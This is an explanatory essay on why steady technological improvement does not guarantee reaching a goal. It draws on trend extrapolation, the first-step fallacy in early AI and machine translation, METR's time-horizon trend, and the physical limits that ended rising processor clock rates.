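# When steady technological improvement does not mean that a goal will be reached

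## The inference from steady improvement to a reached goal

Trend extrapolation is a way of forecasting technology from its past. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the methods in use, describes the usual procedure as fitting a line or curve to historical data and extending it into the future. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) identifies the underlying assumption that the future is a logical extension of the past. People reason the same way informally when they see a technology improve year after year and conclude that it will reach some goal by some date. They are sometimes right, but the conclusion depends on several claims that the trend itself cannot support, and the forecast is no more reliable than the weakest of those claims.

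The plainest case in which the inference fails is a climber trying to reach the Moon by climbing Mount Everest. The summit is 8,848.86 metres above sea level, according to The Independent's *Mount Everest ‘grows by nearly a metre’*, and NASA puts the Moon's average distance at 384,400 km. With the Moon overhead, climbing from sea level to the summit brings the climber about 9 km closer, or about 0.002 per cent of the way. The Moon's distance changes far more over its orbit, from 363,300 to 405,500 km according to Cool Cosmos' *How far away is the Moon?*, a difference of roughly 4,800 times Everest's height.

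Still, the climber makes real progress, since every step up measurably reduces the distance to the Moon. Extrapolating from a climb of one kilometre of height a day gives an arrival in about 1,050 years, but the climber will never arrive, because the mountain stops at 9 km. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a short forum post, names this mistake, though similar comparisons are older, among them the "first-step fallacy" in the criticism of early AI research.

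### The steps of the inference

Written out, the reasoning in the notebook has four steps and a conclusion.

1. The measure has improved at a known rate.
2. It will keep improving as it has until it reaches the level needed (the continuation premise).
3. The goal requires a known level of the measure, L (the threshold premise).
4. Once the measure is at L, nothing else that the goal needs is missing (the sufficiency premise).

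Therefore the goal arrives when the line crosses L.

The *tool* is the technology or method that is improving, such as propeller aircraft rather than aviation, or rule-based translation rather than computing. The definition is narrow because a limit on climbing does not limit rockets. One reader of *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* remarked that Everest would make a good launch site, with its thin air and the latitude of Florida, if anyone could get a rocket up there. The height reached by climbing might therefore be useful to a different tool.

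The *goal* is the outcome someone is forecasting. The forecaster has to state it so that anyone could tell afterwards whether it had happened, for example "a person stands on the Moon" rather than "humanity conquers space".

The *measure* is the number that tracks the tool's improvement. There are usually several to choose from, and the choice can determine whether a trend appears. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, plots American petrol prices in the dollars of each year and finds a long rise up to 1981. When he adjusts for inflation, most of the rise before 1979 disappears.

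*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) has a starker example, in which two measures of the same progress look nothing alike. Suppose that a task consists of n steps and that an AI system gets any one step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task that it completes with probability q has

n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

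steps. At even odds (q = 0.5), an error rate of 1 per cent gives a task of 69 steps, and an error rate of 0.1 per cent gives one of 693. Someone who plots accuracy per step sees a crawl from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Someone who plots task length sees a tenfold rise.

A *ceiling* is a level that the measure cannot pass because of a limit in the given tool, not just in the scale. No tool can exceed 100 per cent accuracy, and that bound puts no limit on n. But if this particular tool will always get at least one step in a thousand wrong, n will never pass 693 at even odds, no matter how smoothly it rose before.

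Each way the inference can fail corresponds to one of its premises. The continuation premise is false if the tool has a ceiling below L or if the causes of the trend run out. This is why the National Research Council tells forecasters to look at the forces behind a trend before they extend it. Mark Twain made the same point in a joke that Armstrong quotes: the Lower Mississippi had become 242 miles shorter in 176 years, so in another 742 years it would be a mile and three-quarters long.

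If nobody knows what level the goal requires, the threshold premise is at fault, even if the measure keeps improving forever. The sufficiency premise is at fault when the measure reaches L but the goal is still not achieved, either because the goal never depended on that measure or because it also depends on something else. The climber's threshold is roughly right, allowing for changes in the Moon's distance as it orbits. His other two premises are false, because the mountain ends before it reaches the Moon, and even on a mountain that tall he would have no air for nearly all of the climb.

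### What each failure does to the date

A false premise does not always ruin a forecast, and how much harm it does depends on how the measure grows. Take exponential growth, in which the measure doubles in every period of length D. If M is the present level, the level after a time t is M × 2^(t/D). Setting that equal to L and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the crossing time:

t = D × log₂(L/M)

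The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. If M = 1 and L = 160 in abstract units, and D = 4 months, there are 7.3 doublings to go and the line crosses L in about 29 months.

If the forecaster set the threshold ten times too low and the goal really needs 1,600, the wait grows by 3.3 doublings, or a little over a year, to about 43 months. Under linear growth, the same mistake makes the wait about ten times longer. A measure that gains one unit every four months takes 53 years to get from 1 to 160, and 533 years to get to 1,600.

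METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, relied on this property in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete with a given probability, here 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take. METR found that the time horizon had doubled around every seven months for six years. It argued that on such a steep trend, measurements that are wrong by a factor of ten change the arrival time by only about two years. This matches the formula, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.

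Errors in the doubling time shift the date more, because t is proportional to D. In the abstract example, a D of seven months instead of four raises t from 29 months to 51. In METR's case, fitting the trend only to data from 2024 and 2025 made the predicted date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier, a larger shift than the tenfold measurement error would have caused.

A ceiling is another kind of trouble altogether. Put one at 100 in the example and the crossing time for 160 is never. What makes this hard to catch is how late it shows. If growth stops dead at the ceiling, the measure stays on its exponential until nearly month 27, less than three months before the predicted crossing. Anyone who had been checking the forecast against the data would have found it correct every time until then. (Real tools tend to slow down before they stop, which gives some warning, though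 perhaps not much.)

A missing component can also leave the goal without a predicted date, even if the trend continues. The measure can reach 160 in month 29, as predicted, and the goal can still be unmet because it also requires something that the measure does not track. The goal is reached only when its last requirement is met, so its date cannot be predicted without a forecast for that requirement.

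Under exponential growth, an error in the threshold L shifts the predicted date moderately, while a ceiling or a missing component means there is no such date. Someone checking a forecast of this kind should therefore probably not spend most of their time estimating L.

That advice assumes that L is at least roughly known, and some people deny this for the most important goals in AI. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that extending a steady line by another year or two often works reasonably well. But it argues that nobody can tell what will happen in the world when the line reaches a given height. Perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text, has fallen steadily, yet nobody can tell in advance which perplexity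 goes with which standard of chess. People have to run the system to find out. If the same is true of the abilities that matter most, nobody can estimate L for the formula, even to within a factor of ten.

A measure whose levels mean something on their own partly answers this objection. METR's full paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), sets L at 167 hours, one month of human work, partly because a new employee begins to generate economic value after around a month, so a system with that horizon might learn the context of a job as a person does. This supports the choice of number but falls well short of showing that anything in particular happens at that level. The paper claims only that it cannot rule out a transformative effect.

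As of March 2025, the projected date was mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide. METR tested how firm the date was by perturbing its data thousands of times to allow for the limited set of tasks and models, noise in the human timings and similar sources of error. It left out any future change in the trend and any doubt about whether its test tasks resemble real work, and it attributes most of its uncertainty to those two omissions. The narrow interval therefore covers only the first step of the inference, the observed rate, and not the continuation and sufficiency premises. METR is open about this, but the interval is easier to repeat than its caveats.

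### Sound extrapolation and the opposite error

Armstrong still recommends extrapolation when the situation is stable, when the forecaster knows little about what drives the series, or when experts are likely to be biased. He writes that large errors are likely when the assumption that things will continue as they have "has no basis". He thinks that people who know what causes a trend should judge whether it will change, and he doubts that the data alone can settle the question.

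Armstrong's example of petrol prices shows the difference that such knowledge can make. In 1981, simply extending the curve would have predicted steeply rising prices. But the latest jump came from collusion among oil producers, and economists expect collusion to break down. A forecaster who took that into account could have drawn a straight line from the 1981 price back to the long-run trend by 1987. Armstrong finds that this forecast would have worked well through 1997 and would have beaten the expert judgements made in 1982. He drew the line long afterwards, which raises the suspicion of hindsight, but he replies that the economist Julian Simon had publicly forecast falling resource prices at the time, on the same reasoning. The method is still extrapolation, but it takes into account what caused the recent rise.

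The error, then, is to leave a premise unexamined, which is easy to do when we hope to reach the goal. Agar and Whatley, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress*, describe a "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that whatever we can picture achieving with technology must be close. People with this bias rely on being able to picture the goal instead of checking the threshold and sufficiency premises.

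The opposite error is to assert a limit without grounds. In a 1962 book, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called one form of this error a failure of nerve (Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints a chapter of the book). His example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when, according to Clarke, all the basic facts of aeronautics were already available.

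Some forecasters also flatten a trend line because the flatter line feels safer. The evidence for this is mixed. Armstrong reports on a large forecasting competition in which researchers later found that damping the trends, so that they weaken with time, improved accuracy, especially over long periods. But the straight-line methods in the same competition produced forecasts that were too low more often than too high. With one common method, 33.1 per cent of actual values six years ahead lay above the upper 95 per cent limit and 8.8 per cent below the lower one, where a well-calibrated forecast would have had about 2.5 per cent on each side. Neither result carries over directly to technology, because the competition used sales figures and other economic series, but the results give no support to the idea that the lower forecast is automatically the prudent one.

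People arguing about AI often make the opposite error by invoking the slogan that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens at a ceiling. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) accepts the slogan but rejects the conclusion people draw from it, that the curve will flatten before it reaches anything that matters. He notes that United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, but in country after country the rates kept falling.

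The numbers in the abstract example illustrate his point. If the ceiling is 100, the measure can't reach L = 160 and the forecast fails. If the ceiling is 10,000, a standard S-curve crosses 160 about three days later than forecast. Both cases have a limit, so "there must be a limit somewhere" doesn't help distinguish them. Someone who claims there is a limit has to say at what level of the measure it lies and why this tool cannot get past it.

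## Early success taken for progress toward the goal

Trend extrapolation requires a series of measurements, but people also forecast from a single early success. When a machine first does something, even to a small degree, they conclude that the rest is a matter of time. Critics of AI call this the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus popularized the name and credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who helped found machine translation research and then became its best-known critic.

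### Distance and direction

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) attributes the phrase "fallacy of the successful first step" to Bar-Hillel, but his endnote to the phrase gives an example from Alvin Toffler's book *Future Shock* and cites nothing by Bar-Hillel. Later in the book, Dreyfus quotes Bar-Hillel's remarks on a June 1966 meeting, published in a newsletter for AI researchers. Bar-Hillel complains there that when people in AI get a computer to do something new, they assume the remaining steps only take technical skill. He thought the step from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little was much smaller than the step from there to doing it well. The passage doesn't use the phrase, but the idea is plainly his.

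Bar-Hillel had argued in much the same way in 1958, against the computer scientist John McCarthy. McCarthy had proposed a program that would reason from stored facts about everyday matters, such as working out how to get from one's desk to the airport. In *Discussion of the Paper*, the printed record of their exchange, Bar-Hillel allows that McCarthy may have prepared the ground for a first step, but calls it a gross exaggeration to claim to be well on the way. The program would have to pick the relevant facts out of countless millions, and he thought this was orders of magnitude harder than getting a machine to find proofs in elementary logic.

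McCarthy agreed that his model would need to be more complex to deal with practical problems. But he maintained that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small example, and that once he had solved them there, adding complexity would be easy. So the two men disagreed about whether the small version of the problem contained the hard part. Early success on a small version is a good sign only if it does.

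Bar-Hillel's complaint was that early success leads people to underestimate the distance left to the goal. Dreyfus thought this too generous, because it grants that the success was a step toward the goal. Nobody can claim even an easy first step, he wrote, without a reason to believe that further steps of that kind would eventually lead to the goal, and the steps might well lead away from it. If the remaining steps are merely harder than the first, a forecast date is too early, perhaps by decades, but if they lead somewhere else, they will not reach the goal at any date.

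One of Dreyfus's examples now supports the milder complaint. He called the enthusiasm over perceptrons, simple networks that learn from examples, a perfect illustration of the fallacy. He cited a June 1963 newspaper report in which Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell announced that a machine able to listen to any conversation and type it out would be in operation by the autumn. No such machine appeared that year. But Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of the deep neural networks behind modern speech recognition. Rosenblatt's approach was roughly right, but his forecast was about half a century too early. He also lacked most of what the task required. Mitchell attributes the later success of such networks to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods, and the web and the chips came largely from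 people working on other things.

### Monkeys, mountaineers and skyscrapers

In the best-known comparison, Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said that the claims about AI were like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Mitchell quotes him to support her argument that people wrongly place narrow and general intelligence on one continuum. For example, she notes that people greeted the chess computer Deep Blue as the start of a revolution in AI, IBM described its Watson system in much the same terms, and others called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence.

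Of these early successes, GPT-3 has the best claim to being progress toward the goal. Its successors kept the same basic design, with more scale and additional training, and they do a great deal that GPT-3 could not. Those who called it progress were at least right that more improvements of the same kind were possible, which is part of what Dreyfus demanded. This doesn't establish how far such improvements can go.

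These comparisons sound alike, but they challenge different premises. The monkey's progress cannot continue, because the tree ends, and it would not be sufficient anyway, because a landing takes far more than height. The same is true of the climber in *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*. Stuart Dreyfus was mocking a claim about how far a field had come. The forum post's writer instead warns against spending effort on work that improves a number but cannot help with the goal, and someone could heed that warning without making any forecast.

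The physicist David Deutsch wrote in 2012 that hoping for artificial general intelligence without a detailed understanding of how it works is like hoping that a skyscraper will fly once it is tall enough. His comparison allows that progress may continue indefinitely, but denies that this is enough to reach the goal, since height does not make things fly. Deutsch argues that people will not build artificial general intelligence until they can explain how it works. Trend extrapolation does not require this understanding, and forecasters who rely on it often have no theory of why the trend should lead to the goal.

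In the discussion under the forum post, one reader asked whether anyone had told Chollet that scaling up bottle rockets is a great way to go to space. (François Chollet is an AI researcher who had argued that enlarging language models would not by itself produce general intelligence.) The joke has a point. A firework on a stick and a Moon rocket work on the same principle, so the small one lies on a continuum with the large one in a way that the tree and the mountain do not. But size alone would not have been enough. Leaving aside gravity and air, the speed that a rocket gains is

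Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass of the rocket with its fuel and m₁ the mass without it. Size does not appear in the equation. A bottle rocket built a thousand times heavier in the same proportions ends up no faster. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s once we allow for losses to gravity and air. With black powder, whose exhaust leaves at roughly 0.8 km/s, the rocket would have to weigh more than 100,000 times as much full as empty. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, at about 4.4 km/s, the ratio falls to between eight and nine. So the principle does carry over, and yet nobody watching early fireworks could have concluded that bigger fireworks would reach orbit. Someone had to change the fuel.

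Another reader described the reverse mistake of working ineffectually on the real problem when work on adjacent problems, even if it looks pointless, would reveal the key components. The history of neural networks supports this, since the fast parallel chips they run on were developed largely for computer graphics. The objection is a good reason to work on adjacent problems, but it doesn't help predict when the goal will be reached. A climber on Everest may learn something about breathing apparatus that astronauts will need, but nobody can use her altitude to predict when they will land.

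### The argument from common sense

Dreyfus's case against the AI of his day comes down to three premises.

1. An early result is progress toward a goal only if the two lie on a continuum, so that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal.
2. They lie on a continuum only if no obstacle of a new kind comes between them.
3. In AI such an obstacle did come between them, namely common-sense knowledge.

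Therefore the early results were no evidence that the goal was near.

Common-sense knowledge here means the many ordinary facts that people use without noticing, and their ability to see which ones matter at a given moment. Dreyfus's best evidence that it was a new kind of obstacle is how researchers chose their problems. STUDENT, a program by Daniel Bobrow of MIT, solved algebra problems stated in English. It cut each sentence at cue words such as "times" and "equals" and tried to form equations from the pieces. If it could not solve the equations, it cut the sentence differently and tried again. The requirement that the equations be soluble thus settled many ambiguities, but ordinary English has no such requirement. STUDENT treated the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication. Bobrow was careful to call his input a restricted subset of English, but his colleague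 Marvin Minsky, a leading figure in the field, wrote in a magazine article that the program "understands English".

When researchers choose a task that avoids an obstacle, their program's success cannot show whether the method would overcome it. Ross Quillian's program for storing word meanings raised the same doubt about size. It held definitions of only 50 to 60 words, and Dreyfus could not find out whether the stored data would grow linearly or exponentially as Quillian added more. Minsky estimated that the program contained a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would need a million. He also admitted that the programs in his collection would bog down as their files grew.

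All this makes the early results poor evidence, but the conclusion that they were no evidence is too strong. Suppose an observer gives an approach a 20 per cent chance of leading to the goal. Suppose also that an approach which does lead there has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at an easy early task, and a dead end has a 70 per cent chance, because easy tasks yield to many methods. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the observer's estimate to

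(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.24

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Success on an easy task is weak evidence that an approach is right, and would be no evidence only if a dead end were equally likely to succeed. If the task instead contains the suspected obstacle, so that the right approach succeeds half the time and a dead end only one time in twenty, then by the same calculation, success raises the observer's confidence in the approach from 20 to 71 per cent. Dreyfus's argument shows that success on tasks without the obstacle is only weak evidence that the goal is near. It does not show that progress is irrelevant or that the goal is far off.

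Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who had worked on machine translation, described the difficulty in his preface to Dreyfus's book. He wrote that Dreyfus takes agonisingly slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, while others see it as a normal part of overcoming enormous difficulties. Both interpretations fit the same pace of progress, so only a specific obstacle could decide between them. Bar-Hillel had already tried to identify one for translation.

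### Machine translation from 1954 to 1966

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English. *First Steps in Mechanical Translation* (Hutchins, 1997) describes it as the first prototype. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organisers had selected sentences to suit these limits. Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, predicted that machines might well be translating several languages in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

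Bar-Hillel wrote in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) that the demonstration proved nothing to the small group of experts but made translation a contest of international prestige, which the Soviet Union soon joined with a concentrated effort. According to his earlier survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the equivalent of about three people worked full-time on the problem in 1952, spending little more than $10,000 a year. By the end of 1958, there were between 200 and 250, and they had spent about $3 million that year.

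Early machine translation researchers made progress. They learned to handle idioms, to make dictionaries smaller and to work out sentence structure mechanically. According to Bar-Hillel, even word-for-word dictionary translation, which researchers simulated by hand in 1952, gave output that an expert reader could usually understand with enough time and effort. Yngve (1964) remembers word-for-word translation as extremely disappointing and apparently useless. He says that simple fixes improved it considerably, but that the result was still far from satisfactory.

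Bar-Hillel's explanation for this pattern was that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. More generally, people who start with the easiest problems succeed often at first, but they learn little from this about the problems still to come.

He also showed how counting can strengthen the illusion. In his example, many of the words in a twenty-word Russian sentence have several English renderings, which together allow a few tens of thousands of translations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, 3⁴ = 81 translations remain, and the program seems to have done more than 99 per cent of the work. But a machine that picked among the 81 at random would find the right one only about once in 81 attempts.

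If the program started with 30,000 possible translations, it has reduced the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick one (the base-2 logarithm of the number of translations) from about 15 to a little over 6. About two fifths of the work remains, even if every choice is equally hard. Bar-Hillel thought the choices were not equally hard, and that no existing method could safely leave fewer than five or six words undecided. He borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the mistake of taking early success for progress toward the goal. He wrote that the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and that no conceivable effort would complete the final few per cent.

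Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) bases its argument on a short story. Little John looks for his toy box, finds it, and is very happy. The story says that "the box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without thinking. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

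Bar-Hillel first considered the obvious remedy of letting the machine look at more of the text. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had prompted much of the research, thought that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would always settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel answered that they do so only for intelligent readers, who in this case already know the usual sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens. No translation dictionary held such facts.

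When colleagues suggested giving the machine the facts, he replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as chimerical. A list of facts would not be enough either, because people endlessly infer new ones. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a human reader would.

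Bar-Hillel identified the obstacle while some groups still expected full automation soon. He did this without trend data, by asking what a human translator uses that the machine lacks. Masterman (1959) disputed an earlier version of the argument, proposing to find what Bar-Hillel's awkward sentences had in common and deal with that. She also changed the goal from "high quality" translation to "reasonably idiomatic" translation, which makes it hard to tell how far the two disagreed. Oettinger (1963) agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

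Bar-Hillel still wanted machines to do the routine work of translation, with a human editor doing the rest. In 1960 he thought that commercial centres working this way had a serious chance within a few years, but by 1962 he no longer found the combination economical. He also worked out, very roughly, why a faster machine alone would not help. Translating a page of Russian science cost about 2 pounds, whether a person or a machine did it. If a hundred scientists then read the page, each would need six minutes for the human translation and twelve for the machine's, so their time would cost 10 pounds for the first and 20 for the second. The total was therefore 12 pounds for the human translation and 22 for the machine's, and halving the price of the machine's work would save only 1 pound.

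ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reported in 1966, long after Dostert's five years had passed. Its members saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and said that early translations of simple or selected text had been deceptively encouraging. Funding then fell sharply. Asia Times (2020) blames the cutback on exaggerated promises about machine translation and says Bar-Hillel foresaw it.

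### What became of the impossible sentence

Machines now translate the sentence. In 2021 even Mitchell, in explaining why AI is hard, listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. A current language model given the story of little John will usually take "pen" to mean a playpen and, if asked why, will mention the size of the box. This success proves little, because the example is famous and the training data may well have included both it and the answer.

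The Winograd Schema Challenge is a better test. Its sentences are designed so that only everyday knowledge can settle what a pronoun refers to. By 2020 the best language models got more than 90% of them right. Mitchell warns that systems often pass language tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts, so this result is not conclusive, but it is far beyond anything Bar-Hillel thought a program could do.

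Bar-Hillel was right about hand-written dictionaries and rules, which never matched the quality of a good human translator working on unrestricted text. Neural networks got past the obstacle by picking up regularities from enormous quantities of text, so nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia. His argument failed where he assumed that people would have to supply the machine's knowledge and a scheme for drawing inferences from it.

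Bar-Hillel (1959) counts machines that learn to translate among the basic problems worth investigating, and objects only to delaying practical systems in the hope of building them. In 1962 he called speculation about such machines premature at best. That was fair at the time, since the successful methods were still decades away.

Bar-Hillel's claims about the goal varied widely in strength, sometimes within one publication. The mildest, that fully automatic translation of high quality would not come in the foreseeable future, held for decades. In 1962 he reported the view that the field had reached an impasse and was unlikely to get out "without a radical change in the whole approach", which turned out to be an excellent forecast. But he also claimed to have very nearly demonstrated that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". His box-in-the-pen example could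 not support that claim, because the argument covers only programs whose knowledge someone has to write down, and he extended it to every imaginable program.

Bar-Hillel asked only for the quality of an average qualified translator and accepted that such people sometimes err, so the fact that machines still make mistakes is a weak defence of his view. By his standard, current systems are probably at or near the goal for ordinary prose in the major languages, and further away for languages with little written text.

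Bar-Hillel's demonstration fails even if such systems do not really understand what they translate. Nirenburg (1995), restating his case as a series of theses, begins with the claim that translation of this quality requires a machine to process meaning. Either current systems do process meaning, which he thought machines could not do, or high-quality translation never required it.

Dreyfus also made a narrow claim and a sweeping one. In 1972 he argued against digital computers that follow heuristic rules, and in a note in his book he left open the possibility that a sufficiently complex neural network could learn. Late in life he wrote that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. Digital systems that converse, translate and write programs are surely some reason to think so. His followers can answer that these systems have no body and no real understanding, and Mitchell found researchers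 still divided in 2021 over whether more data and more layers could supply that understanding. But this answer changes the goal from what a machine can do to how it does it. The early forecasts that Dreyfus attacked were about what machines can do. Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

Engineers built systems that resolve ambiguities like Bar-Hillel's without a detailed theory of how people do it, or of how the systems do. So people can sometimes build an ability before they can explain it, and Deutsch's demand for understanding does not hold in general. But Deutsch was writing about general intelligence, and above all about creativity, and he could fairly answer that choosing the right sense of "pen" is neither.

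## Limits built into a tool

Bar-Hillel could not calculate how far translation programs could go, so he argued from what they lacked. Engineers can often calculate the limit of a physical machine long before anyone gets near it. How they calculate it depends on what causes the limit.

Some limits follow from physical law. The energy in a rocket's fuel, for example, limits how fast its exhaust can leave the engine. A kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen, mixed in the right proportions, releases about 13.4 million joules when it burns. If all that energy went into moving the exhaust, the exhaust would leave at √(2 × 13,400,000) ≈ 5,200 metres per second. The best hydrogen engines reach about 4,500, so no future engine burning the same fuel can beat them by more than about 15 per cent. A chart of past engines would not have shown this limit.

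More often, engineers can push the measure higher but lose something else that users need, such as range or a chip that doesn't overheat. Forecasting under such a trade-off means extending two trend lines, one for the measure and one for the heat produced or fuel used. Other limits exist only because nobody will pay to exceed them. To predict those, a forecaster has to know what customers will pay for as well as how the machine works.

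### Processor clock rates

A processor's clock rate is the number of steps it performs per second. On 11 December 2000, Intel announced a very small experimental transistor and said it would allow processors to run at 10 gigahertz (GHz), or 10 billion steps per second, within five to ten years. Intel's most advanced processor at the time, the Pentium 4, ran at 1.5 GHz. Miller (2000) forwarded the press release to a mailing list the day it came out, in *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor*, and *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reported the same range of dates. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* reprints Intel's list of claims about these chips and dates them to 2005.

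Two months later, Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, predicted that a processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform over a trillion operations per second. Gelsinger was Intel's head of processor architecture, and he had learned from experience to make bold predictions. In 1989, he and his colleagues had extended 20 years of data to 2000 and predicted a clock rate of over 250 MHz, but the actual rate was about six times higher.

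Behind the long rise in clock rates was a set of rules that Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, had worked out at IBM. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. The power that a given area of chip uses for switching is proportional to

P = N × C × V² × f

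where N is the number of transistors in that area, C the electrical capacitance that each one has to charge, V the voltage and f the frequency. Smaller transistors switch faster, so f can rise by k. What happens to the heat then depends on the voltage:

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area (N) | × k² | × k² |
| Capacitance of each (C) | ÷ k | ÷ k |
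| Voltage squared (V²) | ÷ k² | × 1 |
| Frequency (f) | × k | × k |
| Power per area (P) | × 1 | × k² |

In the middle column, the effects on power per area cancel, so engineers get more transistors and a faster clock without making the chip harder to cool. This is Dennard scaling. But if the voltage stops falling, power per area grows as k². Each generation of chips typically shrank dimensions by a factor k of about 1.4, so the heat from each square millimetre would roughly double every generation.

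Dennard and colleagues tested their rules by building transistors at full size and at one-fifth scale. The current and voltage curves matched once they divided the larger transistor's currents and voltages by five. But leakage did not scale in the same way. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and a little current still leaks through below that threshold. At room temperature, the leakage falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts that the gate voltage drops below the threshold. That limit depends on the temperature and on constants of nature, so making the transistor smaller does not improve it. If engineers cut the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts, the current through a switched-off transistor can grow about 2,000-fold. Dennard and colleagues considered cooling the device to compensate, but this would have upset the other scaling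 rules. They concluded that for devices working at room temperature and above, "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired".

This limit was described in print 30 years before it stopped clock speeds from rising. Current leakage limits how far the threshold voltage can be lowered, and with the threshold fixed, a lower supply voltage makes the chip slower. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltages had been falling slowly, if at all, since the generation of chips with 130-nanometre features, which arrived around 2001.

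Clock rates had also been rising faster than Dennard scaling alone could explain. According to Gelsinger, they rose fiftyfold in the 1990s, with better manufacturing contributing a factor of about 13 and design a factor of 4. Much of the design gain came from dividing the work into shorter steps. The steps could not keep getting shorter, since each must contain at least some switching, and shortening them increased power use. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that power per area rose thirtyfold from the mid-1980s, even though engineers were roughly following Dennard's rules for part of that time.

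Anyone could have tested Intel's 10 GHz claim against the power formula, using the company's own list. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors, ran at 1.7 volts and used a 180-nanometre process. The promised chip would have 400 million transistors, run at one volt or less and use a 70-nanometre process. Multiplying the changes in N, C, V² and f shows that, at one volt, the chip would need between eight and nine times as much power as a Pentium 4. Intel claimed in its list that the chip would need significantly less power, which even AnandTech, though enthusiastic, noted was a stretch. The estimate is too high if most of the extra transistors were memory, which according to Gelsinger uses about a tenth of the power of logic. But even if all of them were memory, the chip would need about two thirds more power than a Pentium 4.

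Gelsinger knew how power consumption was rising when he extrapolated clock speeds. The paper that predicts 20 to 30 GHz also says that power consumption rules out "business as usual", and it recommends putting several processors on one chip. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reports his warning that chips on the existing path would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade. He seems to have trusted that engineers would find a way around the problem.

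That trust had some basis. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum comment that reviews the older technical literature, finds that engineers knew about the obstacles long before they became critical, but were much less sure whether anyone would find workarounds. They did find one for another leak, through the insulating layer under the gate, which had become only a few atoms thick. Researchers began looking for better insulating materials in the mid-1990s, and Intel brought out chips using them in 2007. In its 2001 roadmap, the industry had warned that problems without known solutions might block further shrinking as early as 2003, but shrinking continued. So to predict that a known obstacle will stop progress, a forecaster needs a reason why nobody will get past it. For the leak below the threshold, there was such a reason, because the 60-millivolt figure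 does not depend on how well engineers build the transistor.

In May 2004, Intel cancelled the next Pentium 4 and brought forward its chips with two processors, or cores (Burt, 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* quotes Paul Otellini, Intel's president, on the reason: "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W." Later that year Intel also dropped its planned top-speed Pentium 4, which left its fastest chip at 3.8 GHz. This ended a 25-year run in which clock rates had risen more than 750-fold (Gruener, *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*).

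Two cores can use less power than one because a core with a slower clock can run at a lower voltage. If voltage and frequency fall together, power falls roughly as the cube of the frequency, so a core at half speed uses about an eighth of the power. Two such cores can do the same work as one at full speed with about a quarter of the power. In practice the voltage can't fall that far, so the saving is smaller, and it applies only to work that programmers can divide between the cores.

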